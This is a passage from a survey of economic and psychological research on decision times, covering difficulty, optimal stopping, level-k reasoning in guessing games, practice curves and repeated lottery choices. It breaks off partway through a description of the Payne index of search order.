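The problems being compared must also have the same stakes. One cent matters more when the better option is worth 10 cents extra than when it is worth $1 extra, so a trivial choice could look complex because little depends on it. People's preferences must also be similarly distributed in both problems. The 2026 version of Gonçalves's paper adds that less able people respond more to a subsidy. Comparing two groups on the same problem could then reveal differences in ability, but comparing groups given different problems would mix up ability and complexity.

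In the 2024 version, Gonçalves writes that his ongoing experiments with Nunnari and Zarate-Pina confirm both the inverse U and the usefulness of the subsidy, but he gives no figures.

Confidence ratings and the consistency of people's choices are other possible measures of difficulty. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in general neither has to agree with how well people choose. In one example, a person faces four equally likely situations. The better option is worth $10 in two of them and $1 in the other two, and the other option is always worth nothing. She finds the better option about half of the time when it is worth $10, and 90% of the time when it is worth $1. If the problem changes so that these figures become 48% and 95%, she is right more often overall, and her average confidence rises from about 70% to 71.5%. But she earns less,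 $2.88 on average instead of $2.93, because she makes more mistakes when the better option is worth $10.

This cannot happen when people are paid only for being right, as in the savings example. Chambers and colleagues show that average confidence then matches average earnings if people judge and report their confidence correctly. The ratings in Agranov and colleagues' experiment suggest that people often misjudge or misreport it.

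### Discovering the difficulty along the way

In Gonçalves's model, people know from the start how informative their thinking will be. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018), the published version of their 2015 paper, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki consider someone who also has to learn how much the options differ in value. As explained earlier, she should lower her boundary the longer she goes without a clear winner.

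The 2018 paper connects the shape of the boundary to accuracy. If b(t) is the height of the boundary when she stops, the odds that she has chosen the better option are

e^(2v·b(t)/σ²),

with the drift v and the noise σ defined as before. Once the height of the boundary is known, the time it took to get there makes no further difference. With v = 0.5 and σ = 1, she is right 82% of the time if she stops when the boundary is at 1.5, and 62% of the time if it has fallen to 0.5. In any given problem, later choices are therefore less accurate if the boundary falls, more accurate if it rises and equally accurate if it is constant.

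The best boundary eventually falls to zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t. It is approximately

b(t) = 1/[2c(1/s² + t/α²)],

where s is how widely she expects values to vary and α is the noise in her information about each option. If s and α both equal 1, the boundary has fallen to half its original height after one unit of time and to a fifth after four. A higher cost of time lowers it throughout. A wider spread of values raises it, which is why it makes sense to think longer about buying a house than about ordering lunch.

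People tend to be less accurate when they gather more evidence, even though making them wait would improve their choices. This is because they decide when to stop. They stop early if the evidence happens to be strong, and they get strong evidence more often on easy problems. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, averaged over many decisions, these effects always outweigh the benefit of the extra evidence, provided that people's initial expectations about the values are correct.

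That result compares different decisions by the same person. Across people the relationship can reverse, because those who place a higher value on their time stop deliberating sooner and make more mistakes. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why people who answer reflection tests quickly tend to get more answers wrong.

Fudenberg and colleagues also show that almost any pattern of choices and response times could result from optimal stopping if the cost of time can change in any way during a decision. Researchers therefore have to assume something about that cost, usually that it is constant, before they can test the theory.

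### Moving dots and grey lines

In *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, Bhui (2019) tested the falling boundary with a task in which he controlled the values. Each of 23 students at Caltech watched 200 displays of 100 dots. Some dots moved left, some moved right, and the rest moved at random. Students chose a direction and earned money for every dot moving that way, so a small difference between the number moving left and the number moving right made the choice harder and less important. The students knew how these numbers varied, as the theory requires.

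A falling boundary described 21 of the 23 students better than a fixed one. For 16 of them, the approximate formula above was the best description, although it had no more adjustable parameters than the fixed boundary. Both kinds of boundary reproduced the average times and accuracy well. They differed mainly in the slowest answers, because the fixed boundary predicted more very long response times than Bhui observed. This was especially true when the numbers of dots were close, which is when a falling boundary saves the most time.

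Each additional second of response time was also associated with a drop in accuracy of about one point, after Bhui accounted for the difference in dots. A fixed boundary could also produce this pattern if a student picked up evidence faster on some displays than on others.

The experiment is better evidence for the shape of the boundary than for the claim that people spend the right amount of time. Bhui did not charge students for time but estimated each student's cost of time from how long they took, so a student who was far too slow would appear to have a low cost. Most choices also involved little money. The two directions differed by about 8 dots on average, worth 1.6 cents in the first half of the experiment and 3.2 cents in the second, and students spent around four seconds on each display.

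Bhui makes a related point about the experiments of Oud and colleagues, in which people did better when the experimenters limited their time. In the most similar of those experiments, the time limits raised total earnings by an average of only 15 cents, when the average participant earned $18.29. This is evidence of a mistake that cost participants very little. The most comprehensive reanalysis of perceptual experiments, which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2015, is less favourable to Bhui, since it mostly supported fixed boundaries. People may keep their boundaries fixed in these experiments because they have less to gain from lowering them when the reward does not depend on how difficult the problem is.

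In *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, Duffy and Smith (2020) had 112 people choose the longest of two to six grey lines, 100 times each. Participants could view only one line at a time and had up to a minute. They earned more for longer lines, so Duffy and Smith knew exactly what each option was worth. In the difficult sets, the second-longest line was one pixel shorter than the longest, and choosing it would cost about 2.5 cents if that round counted for payment. In the easy sets, the second-longest line was 31 pixels shorter, and the same mistake would cost 76 cents.

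People took longer and made more mistakes when the lines were closer in length, when there were more of them and when they were longer. The difficult sets took the most time, even though the least was at stake in them, so there was no sign of an inverse U. Gonçalves's model may not apply here, because nobody told the participants that the sets differed in difficulty, and they could discover how close the lines were only by looking at them one by one.

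Wrong choices took 15.7 seconds on average and right ones 12.3, a gap of 28%. Most of this gap arises because hard sets produce both slow answers and mistakes. When Duffy and Smith accounted for the difficulty of the set, the number of lines, practice and each person's usual speed, wrong choices took less than 4% longer than right ones. The remaining difference is too large to be due to chance and is in the direction Fudenberg and colleagues predict, but it is too small to help much in judging whether a particular slow answer is wrong.

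Slow choices can also be worse outside the laboratory. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter found in 2026 that faster decisions in chess tended to be better, according to AlphaGalileo's *Complex decisions*. Sunde suggests that players often recognise a good move at once, and that those who do not grasp a position quickly find it hard to work out a good move by calculation. Better players and easier positions could produce the same pattern, so it does not show that deciding faster improves a player's moves.

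### Charging people for time

When Hausfeld and Resnjanskij charged people for time, people made more errors on the decisions that took them longer. But when time was cheaper, people took longer and the extra time reduced their errors.

In their data, the difficulty of the slow choices depended on the student as well as on the lotteries. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points per additional second. Adjusting for the difference in the lotteries' average payouts reduced that drop only to 1.2 points, but adjusting for the difference in value according to each student's own attitude to risk reduced it to 0.1. A researcher who ranked the pairs by their payouts alone would therefore have missed most of the difficulty.

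The students decided faster when time cost more, as optimal stopping predicts, but the size of the response is harder to explain. The average response time fell from 3.05 seconds to 1.77 when a second cost 10 cents. When the price tripled to 30 cents, it fell only to 1.70, and the estimated chance of choosing the better lottery stayed at about 67%. In the symmetric version of Gonçalves's model, tripling the cost for someone who is right 67% of the time should cut her deliberation by almost 90% and her accuracy to about 56%.

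This calculation probably exaggerates the discrepancy. If the students already found the 180 choices tedious, they had a reason to hurry besides the money, so tripling the price did not triple their incentive to hurry. Those who paid 30 cents may also have concentrated harder, since they seem to have gathered evidence slightly faster. Some of the similarity could also be due to chance, since different students faced the two prices. Still, having to pay for time at all seems to have affected these students much more than the exact price did.

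## Decision time as a count of reasoning steps in games

The best move in a game depends on what the other players do, and they may be trying to predict each other too. Economists often describe this with level-k reasoning, which classifies players by how many rounds of prediction they make. The usual example is the guessing game, also known as the beauty contest. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

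A level-0 player does not think about the others and is usually assumed to name a number at random, so the average is 50. A level-1 player expects this and names two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects the others to name 33, so she names 22. Further steps lead to 15, then 10, and so on towards the equilibrium at zero.

Researchers usually infer a player's level from the number she chooses. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020), in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, point out that this is circular. The researcher infers from a choice of 22 that the player took two steps of reasoning, and then uses those two steps to explain the choice. She might have chosen 22 for another reason, such as its being her age. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier use response times as separate evidence, on the assumption that each step takes time.

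### Adding up the steps

In their model, a player takes another step as long as its value is at least as great as the mental effort it costs. Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, work out what has to be true of people's decisions to stop thinking for such a rule to describe them. The value of a step is the most that the player could gain by replacing her current choice with the best one, considering everything the others might do. If step j takes τ_j seconds, a player who stops after k steps takes

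T(k) = τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_k.

If each step of reasoning takes five seconds, someone who names 33 after one step takes five seconds, and someone who names 22 after two steps takes ten. Decision time then measures how many steps a person took, at least among people who think equally fast about the same game.

A larger prize complicates the use of decision time to count reasoning steps. It makes further steps worthwhile, so players should reason more deeply, and if each step took the same time, they would never decide faster. But people tend to choose faster when the options differ more in value, so Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier expect each step to be quicker when it is worth more. For example, a player might take two steps of six seconds each for a small prize and three steps of three seconds each for a large one, which would reduce her decision time from twelve seconds to nine even though she reasoned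 more deeply.

### Guesses and boxes in Cologne

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier tested the model on 128 students in Cologne, none of whom studied economics or psychology. The students played the guessing game once, in groups of 32, for a prize worth €12.50. Nearly half chose numbers above about 42, which count as level 0. Another 38 chose numbers closest to level 1, while 12 chose numbers closest to level 2 and 11 chose numbers closest to level 3.

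As the model predicts, estimated response time rose by about five seconds per level, from 18 seconds at level 0 to 23 at level 1 and 28 at level 2. But a level-0 player by definition takes no reasoning steps, so those 18 seconds must have gone on something else, such as reading the screen or wondering what to do. They make up almost two thirds of the time at level 2. Differences in level also explained only about 15% of the variation in response times, so a researcher can infer little about one student's level from her response time.

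The pattern came mainly from students who did well on a reflection test. Among the low scorers, each level added only 1.4 seconds, which could easily be due to chance. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier suggest that some of them picked numbers at random, and a few happened to land near 22 or 15.

The students also played several versions of the "11–20 game". In the original version, ten boxes in a row contain 11 to 20 points, in increasing order. Two players each choose a box and keep its points. A player earns a bonus of 20 points if her box is immediately to the left of the other player's. The obvious choice is the box with 20, which counts as level 0. The best reply to it is the box with 19, which earns 39 points, and the best reply to that is the box with 18. In a "flat" version, every box except the last contains 17 points, so a player who reasons beyond the first step gives up no additional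 points.

Higher levels again took longer, by roughly 0.7 seconds per level in both versions. In the version with rising amounts, however, students who took the 20 were estimated to take longer than students at levels 1, 2 and 3, although they had supposedly not reasoned at all. Some of them may have considered the 19 and the 18, decided that they could not predict the other player, and settled for the safe amount.

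Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier then varied the incentives, with these results:

| Change | Average level before | Average level after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising amounts, bonus raised from 20 to 40 | 1.51 | 1.71 | −2.4 s |
| Flat amounts, bonus raised from 20 to 40 | 1.46 | 1.58 | +1.9 s |
| Flat amounts, lowered from 17 to 14 | 1.77 | 1.28 | +1.9 s |

In the game with rising amounts, a higher bonus made students reason more deeply in less time. This rules out a fixed time per step, and Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier conclude that the steps became faster. The direct evidence for that is weaker, because the drop in the time added by each step, from about 1.2 seconds to 0.2, was only marginally significant (p = 0.058) and was smaller when they compared each student only with herself.

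The flat game fits the model less well. The higher bonus raised the average level by only 0.12, which at 0.7 seconds per level accounts for less than a tenth of a second of extra time. Students at the same level took about 1.7 seconds longer when the bonus was higher, whereas the model predicts they would be faster. A bigger bonus may have made them more careful in general, an effect the model does not include.

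Lowering the flat amounts made students reason less and take longer. In the model, this happens because the first step is worth less and so takes longer. Leaving the box with 20 meant giving up 6 points instead of 3, so the choice was probably closer for many students.

Response times were perhaps most useful in a version of the game where the level-k account fails. From left to right, its boxes contain 19, 18 and so on down to 11, then 20. The best replies are the same as before, but between a quarter and a third of students took one of the two leftmost boxes, which would require eight or nine steps of reasoning. At 0.7 seconds each, nine steps should have added about six seconds, but response times did not rise with the level. A simpler explanation is that these students took the largest amount that could still win the bonus, which needs no chain of reasoning.

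### Watching guesses change

A player's final answer and response time do not show what she considered before answering. In *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015) also recorded provisional guesses. They gave 60 students at New York University three minutes to choose a number from 1 to 100 and let them change it as often as they liked. A student won $10 if her number was closer to two thirds of the average than the numbers chosen by eight students who had played earlier. As in the later experiment in *Complex for Whom?*, only the number selected at a randomly drawn second counted. Because the other eight had already played, she did not have to consider how they would react to the unusual rules.

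Three of the students ended on 33, the level-1 answer, but reached it in very different ways. Agranov and colleagues classified students as naive if they chose a number above 64 at any time after the first 40 seconds. Choosing such a number can never do better than choosing 64. They classified 47% as naive, although only about 10% of all students finished above 64. The naive students' guesses averaged 51.6 over the three minutes, close to what the theory assumes for level 0. The other students, whom they call sophisticated, averaged 33.6 and lowered their guesses over time.

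The naive students also took longer to settle on a number. They changed it 51 times on average, compared with 9 for the sophisticated students, and made their last change after 163 seconds rather than 97. If the last change marks the end of deliberation, those who understood less deliberated longer, which is the opposite of the relationship found in Cologne.

The rules probably explain much of this difference. In Cologne, a student who was guessing could submit any number and move on. In New York, she had to stay for the full three minutes, so if she had no reason to prefer one number to another, she might as well keep clicking. The definition of naive also contributes, since a student who changes her number 51 times has many more chances to land above 64. But the experiment shows that confused students can spend a lot of time on a choice.

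Agranov and colleagues also ran ordinary versions of the task, in which only the last number counted. Students with 30 seconds averaged 42.8 and students with 180 seconds averaged 36.4, close to the average provisional guesses at those times (41.7 and 36.7). More time therefore seems to lower the average guess, as expected if reasoning steps take time. But with just over 60 students in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

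### Usually slow, or slow for once

Gill and Prowse (2022), in *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking*, used repeated play to distinguish people who are generally slow from individual decisions that take longer than usual. At the University of Arizona, 780 students played ten rounds of the guessing game in fixed groups of three. The target was 70% of the average, the prize was $6 per round, and players had 90 seconds to choose. After each round they saw everyone's numbers.

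Students whose average response time was a minute longer won about 6 percentage points more of their rounds, earned 38 cents more per round and named slightly lower numbers. Students at level 2 or above took about three seconds longer than those at levels 0 and 1. This fits the idea that reasoning takes time, but the difference is small compared with the average response time of 27 seconds.

Gill and Prowse next compared each student's decisions across rounds in which she faced the same situation. They defined 11 situations by what had happened in the previous round, such as losing with the highest number. When a student took a minute longer than she normally did in a situation, her chance of winning fell by about 6 percentage points and her earnings fell by 27 cents. She was also more likely to raise her number and less likely to choose zero.

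So we should expect a student who typically takes ten seconds longer than another to win slightly more often, but to do slightly worse on a day when she takes ten seconds longer than she usually does. A long response time can mean that she is a careful player or that she is stuck, and we can't tell which from a single response time.

Gill and Prowse explain the second result with the same kind of cost-benefit model. When a player finds a decision hard, each step takes more effort and time, so she may complete fewer steps even though she spends longer deciding. They warn that making her hurry would not necessarily help.

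The study also uses average times to measure how complex each situation is, after adjusting for which students faced it and in which round. Students decided fastest, in 15 seconds, after all three players had chosen zero. They were slowest, at 30 seconds, after winning outright with the middle number. For example, if three players name 10, 20 and 45, the target is 17.5 and 20 wins. The winner then has to guess how far the highest player will come down and whether the lowest will go back up. The other nine situations took between 25 and 28 seconds.

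These differences make sense, although Gonçalves's warning about using time to measure complexity applies here too. About 37% of the students hardly changed their response times between situations. Students at higher levels were more likely to adjust, by about 3 percentage points per level.

### Skipping the steps

In the additive model, a player reaches each answer by way of the ones before it, but some players can skip those steps. In a two-player guessing game, the lower number always wins because the target is below the average, which is the midpoint between the two numbers. Anyone who notices this can choose zero immediately, without thinking about what the other player expects. A researcher counting steps from 50 would attribute that choice to a very long chain of reasoning. Wei Chen and Ian Krajbich describe some of the learning as sudden in an experiment where 59 people played a two-player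 version 30 times.

Players who remember an answer skip the reasoning steps, as Rubinstein suspected some students did in the traveller's dilemma. Agranov and colleagues dropped about a quarter of their participants for having played or heard of the guessing game.

Some players may reason further than their answers suggest. In the four Cologne sessions, the targets were between 27 and 32, and 33 would have done best of all the level-k answers. A student who reasoned all the way to zero, then realised that most of the others would not, should have raised her answer to about 30. Her answer would count as level 1, but she would have taken unusually long. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier did not measure what students believed about each other, so they cannot distinguish her from a slow student who took one step.

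Experiments with time limits give mixed evidence about depth of reasoning. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report an experiment they ran with Zhang on games with three moves for each player. Time pressure led more people to use simple rules such as level-1 reasoning, as the additive model would predict. But when Lindner and Sutter gave people 15 seconds to read the instructions of the 11–20 game and choose, play moved closer to equilibrium. Players in that equilibrium randomize over several amounts, so hurried people who click at random can look sophisticated. Lindner and Sutter acknowledge that this may partly explain their result.

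Some slow moves in games involve little reasoning about other people. In the bargaining experiments of *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (2023), buyers took longer to reject an offer when rejecting it meant giving up more, because close choices usually take longer. When sellers could see these times, buyers also had an incentive to fake them, and under some conditions they did.

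Researchers can measure depth of reasoning without relying on time by replacing the other players with computers. In the guessing games of *Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect*, people played against computers that followed set rules, such as level-1 reasoning or the equilibrium, while a camera tracked their eyes. The best answer then depends on the computers' rule, so researchers can score each choice directly, regardless of how quickly the player made it.

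## How decision times fall with practice

People make similar choices faster with practice, even without feedback. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, gave 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries, and each menu came up five times. Participants didn't see any results until the end, and nobody could leave with their money in the first hour, so they had little reason to rush. Their average response time still fell from 20.7 seconds in the first round to 8.1 in the fifth.

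The fall in decision times with practice is larger than most of the differences that economists try to explain with response times. If an experimenter put all the risky choices at the end of a session, they would look much faster than the safe ones.

### The practice curve

Psychologists often describe the effect of practice with a power curve,

T(n) = T∞ + B·n^(−α),

where T(n) is the response time on the nth attempt. T∞ is the time a person would still need after unlimited practice, B is how much longer than that she takes on her first attempt, and α determines how quickly the gap closes.

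Suppose that T∞ is 2 seconds for Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants, about as long as it takes to move a mouse and click. Setting B to 18.7 makes the first attempt take 20.7 seconds. If α is 0.7, the second attempt takes 2 + 18.7 × 2^(−0.7), or 13.5 seconds, and the fifth takes 8.1 seconds.

The main rival is an exponential curve,

T(n) = T∞ + B·e^(−α(n−1)),

in which each attempt closes the same share of the remaining gap. In the last column of the table, T∞ is 8 seconds and each attempt closes 57% of the gap.

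| Round | Observed average | Power curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7 s | 20.7 s | 20.7 s |
| 2 | 13.3 s | 13.5 s | 13.5 s |
| 3 | 10.7 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |
| 4 | 9.4 s | 9.1 s | 9.0 s |
| 5 | 8.1 s | 8.1 s | 8.4 s |
| 20 | not run | 4.3 s | 8.0 s |

Both curves fit five rounds well, but they predict different times for later rounds. The exponential curve implies that the participants had almost finished improving, while the power curve implies that their times would have nearly halved again by round 20. An economist who wants to discard the practice rounds and keep the rest needs to know which curve is right.

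Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued in 1981 that the power curve describes practice in a wide range of tasks. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort replied that the power curve describes averages over many people, and that an exponential curve fits individual learners better. Averaging exponential curves can produce what looks like a power curve. Suppose two people both start 10 seconds above their final times, and each attempt closes 50% of the remaining gap for one and 10% for the other. Both follow exponential curves, but their average gap falls from 10 seconds to 7, 5.3 and 4.3, so it shrinks by 30%, then 24%, then 19%. This slowdown is typical of a power curve. The averages in the table pool 308 people, so they cannot show which curve individuals follow.

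### What people get better at

Participants decide faster with practice partly because they learn where the prizes and probabilities appear on the screen and can read them sooner. They may also calculate faster, remember what they chose last time, or settle what they want, for example by deciding how much risk they are willing to take.

People may decide faster with practice because they know the screen, calculate faster, remember earlier answers or have settled what they want. Remembering an answer helps only when the same menu comes back, but the other gains should carry over to new menus. Someone who has settled what she wants should also make more consistent choices. An experimenter could therefore better distinguish these gains by including some new menus in the last round. Dohmen and Gerasimou's last round contained only familiar menus, so its response times combine all these gains.

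The best-known account of remembering is instance theory, which the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed in 1988. Each time a person solves a problem, she stores a memory of the solution. When the problem returns, she starts to work it out again while retrieving all her stored memories of it at once, and she gives whichever answer comes first. The more memories she has, the more likely it is that one of them comes quickly. If retrieval times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 seconds, the fastest of two memories takes 6 seconds on average and the fastest of three takes 4. This is a power curve with α equal to 1, and other assumptions about retrieval times give other values.

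Logan's theory works well for arithmetic, where the stored answer is usually right. In a choice between lotteries, someone might pick one almost at random the first time and then keep retrieving that choice. She would come to choose quickly and consistently without having worked out which lottery she prefers.

Dohmen and Gerasimou's data suggest that most people did more than retrieve their first answers. In the first round, 60% of participants contradicted themselves directly, choosing one lottery over another from one menu and doing the opposite from a different menu. By the last round, only 31.5% did. The share with intransitive choices fell from 25% to 12%. People who only retrieved their first answers would have repeated their contradictions, so many participants must have changed some answers in ways that made their choices more consistent.

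### The same lotteries, spread out or in a row

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) tested repetition more directly, with 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students chose between lotteries whose payoffs depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In one hard question, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

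In the first part of the session, students answered 40 questions without knowing that only ten of them were different. Each question appeared four times, with others in between. On one of those occasions, students could also pay a token to let a coin decide, and the times below leave that version out. After a short investment task, they answered seven of the ten questions again, three times in a row each. This time they knew about the repetition in advance. The results for the hard question above were:

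| Repetitions | First time | Second time | Third time | Students who changed their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 13.1 s | 8.0 s | 7.5 s | 39% |
| In a row | 10.4 s | 2.9 s | 2.3 s | 48% |

Familiarity with the screen probably explains some of the fall in decision times in the spread-out part. The average time fell by about 3 seconds, from 6.5 to 3.4, on questions where one lottery was plainly better whatever the die showed, and by about 7 seconds, from 14.3 to 7.2, on hard questions. If familiarity saved the same number of seconds on both, it would account for a little under half of the fall on the hard questions.

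Simple retrieval cannot explain the rest, because too many students changed their answers. A figure of 39% is roughly what we would see if every student picked their favourite of the two lotteries 85% of the time. Across the four hard questions, 90% of students changed their choice at least once, while almost nobody did on the easy ones.

The 10.4 seconds in the second row are also hard to explain with the theory. By then the students had seen the question four times, and their third answer to the ordinary version had taken only 7.5 seconds. They may have forgotten the question during the investment task, or they may now have been making a single decision for all three repetitions.

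The response times on later repetitions support the second explanation. When hard questions were repeated in a row, the median time on the second and third repetitions was 2 seconds, about what students needed to select a lottery and press "Submit". They can hardly have weighed the lotteries again in that time, but nearly half of them changed their choice. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked them about this afterwards, 79% of those who had switched said they had done so on purpose. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

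Agranov and Ortoleva paid each student for only one randomly drawn answer to these questions, so a student who switched between two lotteries left it to chance which one counted. Someone who maximises expected utility gains nothing from this, since a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two. But some people may like to hedge when they cannot decide. Low stakes do not seem to explain the switching. When Agranov and Ortoleva gave 26 Caltech students one of the hard questions three times in a row, with prizes ten times as large, half of them switched.

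Many of the students who answered in two seconds were unwilling to commit to either lottery. They answered quickly because they had done the thinking a few seconds earlier. A researcher who saw only the two-second answers might take them as signs of a strong preference.

In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated the experiment with 49 students at the University of Southern California and also tracked their mouse movements. The lotteries appeared in the two upper corners of the screen, and students had to start moving the mouse within half a second of seeing them. Someone torn between the lotteries tends to drift towards one before choosing the other, so a large detour from the straight path is a sign of conflict.

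Response times fell with repetition in both parts of the experiment, but students' paths became more direct only when the repetitions came in a row. When the repetitions were spread out, students answered faster but their paths stayed about as indirect. They had probably become better at reading or calculating without becoming any surer of what they wanted.

The detours also predicted switching better than response times did. Once Adamo and Coricelli accounted for the type of question, response times had no clear relationship with switching. However, the link between detours and switching in the spread-out part came entirely from 12 students who sometimes chose a plainly worse lottery there and who may have been paying little attention. A modest decline in the detours could also go unnoticed in such a small sample.

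### Settling what one wants

Other experiments suggest that people become surer with practice. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, had people compare public goods, private goods and sums of money in pairs, in random order. Respondents became faster and more consistent as they went on. Such comparisons repeat the same goods in new pairs, so remembering an earlier answer does not help much.

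Changes in consistency help explain why someone decides faster with practice. If she lowers her boundary, out of carelessness or tiredness, she should become faster but less consistent. To become both faster and more consistent, she has to gather better evidence per second, as she would if she knew more clearly what each good was worth to her.

Kingsley and Brown (2010), in *Preference uncertainty, preference learning*, reach a similar conclusion from a statistical model of paired choices. They found that the random part of people's valuations shrank significantly with experience, and they interpret this as people learning to tell the goods apart. But people could also give fast and consistent answers by switching to a simpler decision rule, such as always taking the larger sum of money, so the pattern does not prove that they discovered preferences they already had.

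Brown and colleagues found that choices were slightly more reliable for private goods than for public ones, and more reliable when people compared a good with money than when they compared two goods. Most people have bought things for themselves many times, but few have ever had to put a price on a public good. If experience helps people settle their preferences, they should start out less certain about public goods.

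Agranov and Ortoleva reject the idea that their students were still discovering what they wanted, because 71% of them switched even in the later part of the session. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the share who switched on the hard questions fell from 90% to 70%, and because students knew by then that each question would repeat, which made it easy to switch on purpose.

Some people may also have decided that they were indifferent between certain lotteries. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that only 11% of their participants made all 75 choices in line with one strict ranking of the lotteries. The figure rose to 26% when they counted switching between two lotteries as indifference. But in Agranov and Ortoleva's questionnaire, only one student gave indifference as the reason for switching.

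Dohmen and Gerasimou also used speed to judge whether people had stable preferences with some indifference or preferences that fluctuated. They classified people who averaged less than 10.67 seconds as more likely to have stable preferences. This cutoff is hard to defend because it was the median for a comparison group of only 15 people, and some people are quicker than others. Indifference should, if anything, make people slower, because choices between options they value about equally take longest.

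### One long pause in a repeated game

Players in a repeated game can settle on a rule rather than a preference. Schotter and Trevino (2020), in *Is response time predictive of choice?*, had 84 students at New York University play such a game for 50 rounds, each with the same partner. In each round, a student chose between a safe action that paid nothing and a risky one that cost 18 points. The risky action paid back the value of an investment if that value was above 100, or if it was between 0 and 100 and the partner also took the risk. It always lost if the value was below 0. With a value of 60, two students who both took the risk earned 42 points each, while one who took it alone lost 18.

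Students did not know the value, but each received a fairly accurate private estimate of it. A sensible strategy is to choose a threshold and take the risk whenever the estimate is above it. In the last 25 rounds, about 90% of the students behaved this way. The median threshold was about 21, well below the theoretical prediction of 35.

Schotter and Trevino asked whether long pauses in the early rounds could reveal these thresholds. On average, the estimate a student saw when taking longest, or second longest, during the first 25 rounds was close to the threshold that student used later. This makes sense because people choose slowly when the options are close in value. But the errors for individual students were large, with a standard deviation of almost 50 points.

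They then looked at each student's two longest pauses and chose the one at the estimate nearer to the student's later threshold. If no earlier estimate had been nearer, they called the student an "intuitionist", someone who had a threshold in mind from the start and stopped to think as soon as it mattered. If the student had already passed over a nearer estimate without such a pause, they called her a "learner". There were 37 intuitionists and 39 learners.

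Learners were no slower than intuitionists. Their long pauses lasted about as long but came later, in round 14 for the median learner compared with round 4 for the median intuitionist. In the last 25 rounds, the two groups' average thresholds did not differ significantly.

Part of the gap between rounds 4 and 14 follows from the definitions. A student who pauses in round 4 has seen only three earlier estimates, any of which could make her a learner. If pauses were unrelated to thresholds, a student who paused in round 4 would count as an intuitionist about one time in four, and one who paused in round 14 about one time in fourteen.

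Students took a median of 3.07 seconds before the pause, 8.23 during it and 2.48 afterwards. Times peak at the pause because Schotter and Trevino selected it from each student's two longest times. The drop from 3.07 to 2.48 could be ordinary practice. It is more telling that, after the pause, response times depended less on how close the estimate was to the threshold. We would expect this if students had stopped weighing up each case and started applying a rule.

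The thresholds give better evidence that some people knew what to do sooner. Between the first and second halves of the game, the median intuitionist's threshold moved by 5.7 points and the median learner's by 10.5. Schotter and Trevino also ran a version in which 20 other students had to state a threshold before each round. Nine barely changed it from the beginning, while seven tried widely different thresholds before settling down, and by the last rounds the two groups were indistinguishable.

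### Carry-over from the previous question

Practice usually refers to gains that build up over many questions, but a person can also save time by reusing her thinking from the previous question. Banavar and Bornstein, in *Independent, not irrelevant*, give the example of someone choosing between $5 today and $10 in 30 days. She imagines what she could buy in a month, hesitates and decides to wait. The next question offers $5 today or $13 in 35 days. She does not need to imagine the future again, because the later payment is $3 larger than the one she just accepted and the wait is only five days longer. In the drift diffusion model, she would have a higher drift rate on the second question and answer it faster.

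This differs from Logan's retrieval because she has never seen the second question before. It also differs from pressing the same key again out of habit, which Banavar and Bornstein account for separately in their models. They test whether changes in the amounts, delays or probabilities from one question to the next also matter.

In three data sets with 636 people in total, the order of the questions affected the preferences that the models estimated. People chose between lotteries, between money now and later, or between sure amounts and gambles with partly unknown odds. In the experiment with partly unknown odds, accounting for the previous question reclassified some people from averse to such gambles to fond of them, and others from fond to averse.

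Researchers usually put questions in random order to deal with problems like this. This works for comparing large groups, because the effects of order tend to average out. It works less well for judging one person, who sees only one order. By chance, Ann may get most of her difficult questions just after similar ones and answer them quickly, while Ben gets the same questions after unrelated ones and has to start afresh each time. Ann would then seem to have stronger preferences than Ben, even if they want the same things.

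Subjects answered Agranov and Ortoleva's hard question 5.1 seconds faster the second time when other questions came in between, and 7.5 seconds faster when the repeat followed immediately. Dohmen and Gerasimou shuffled their menus in the middle three rounds, so the same menu could occasionally appear twice in a row there too. Researchers who record how similar each question is to the previous one can at least check whether the quickest answers are mostly repeats of recent thinking.

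## How repeated choosers come to use shortcuts

A practice curve shows how much faster people become, but not whether they have changed how they choose. Someone who has answered thirty questions about dated payments may still weigh both amounts and both delays, only more quickly, or she may have started to compare only the amounts. Her response times fall in either case, but if she ignores the delays, we can no longer infer from her choices how much she minds waiting.

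*Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements* explains how eye tracking could show whether people are applying the same strategy more efficiently or have switched to a new one. People who keep the same strategy should read each item faster and go back to it less often, but still look at the same information in the same order. People who switch should search differently, and the paper cites studies in which they did. It also lists three well-established effects of repetition: people decide faster, use less information and become more accurate. Using less information would normally make decisions worse, so people may be learning what they can safely ignore.

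### Recording what people look at

Process tracing means recording which pieces of information people look at and in what order. One method hides each piece in an on-screen box that opens only while the mouse pointer is over it. Another uses an eye-tracker, a camera that records where a person looks. Opening boxes takes some effort, which may discourage people from looking, so eye-tracking is probably better for large tables of information.

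The Payne index, named after the decision researcher John Payne, summarises the order of search. A move between two attributes of the same option is integrative, and a move between two options on the same attribute is comparative. The index is

(integrative moves − comparative moves)/(integrative moves + comparative moves),

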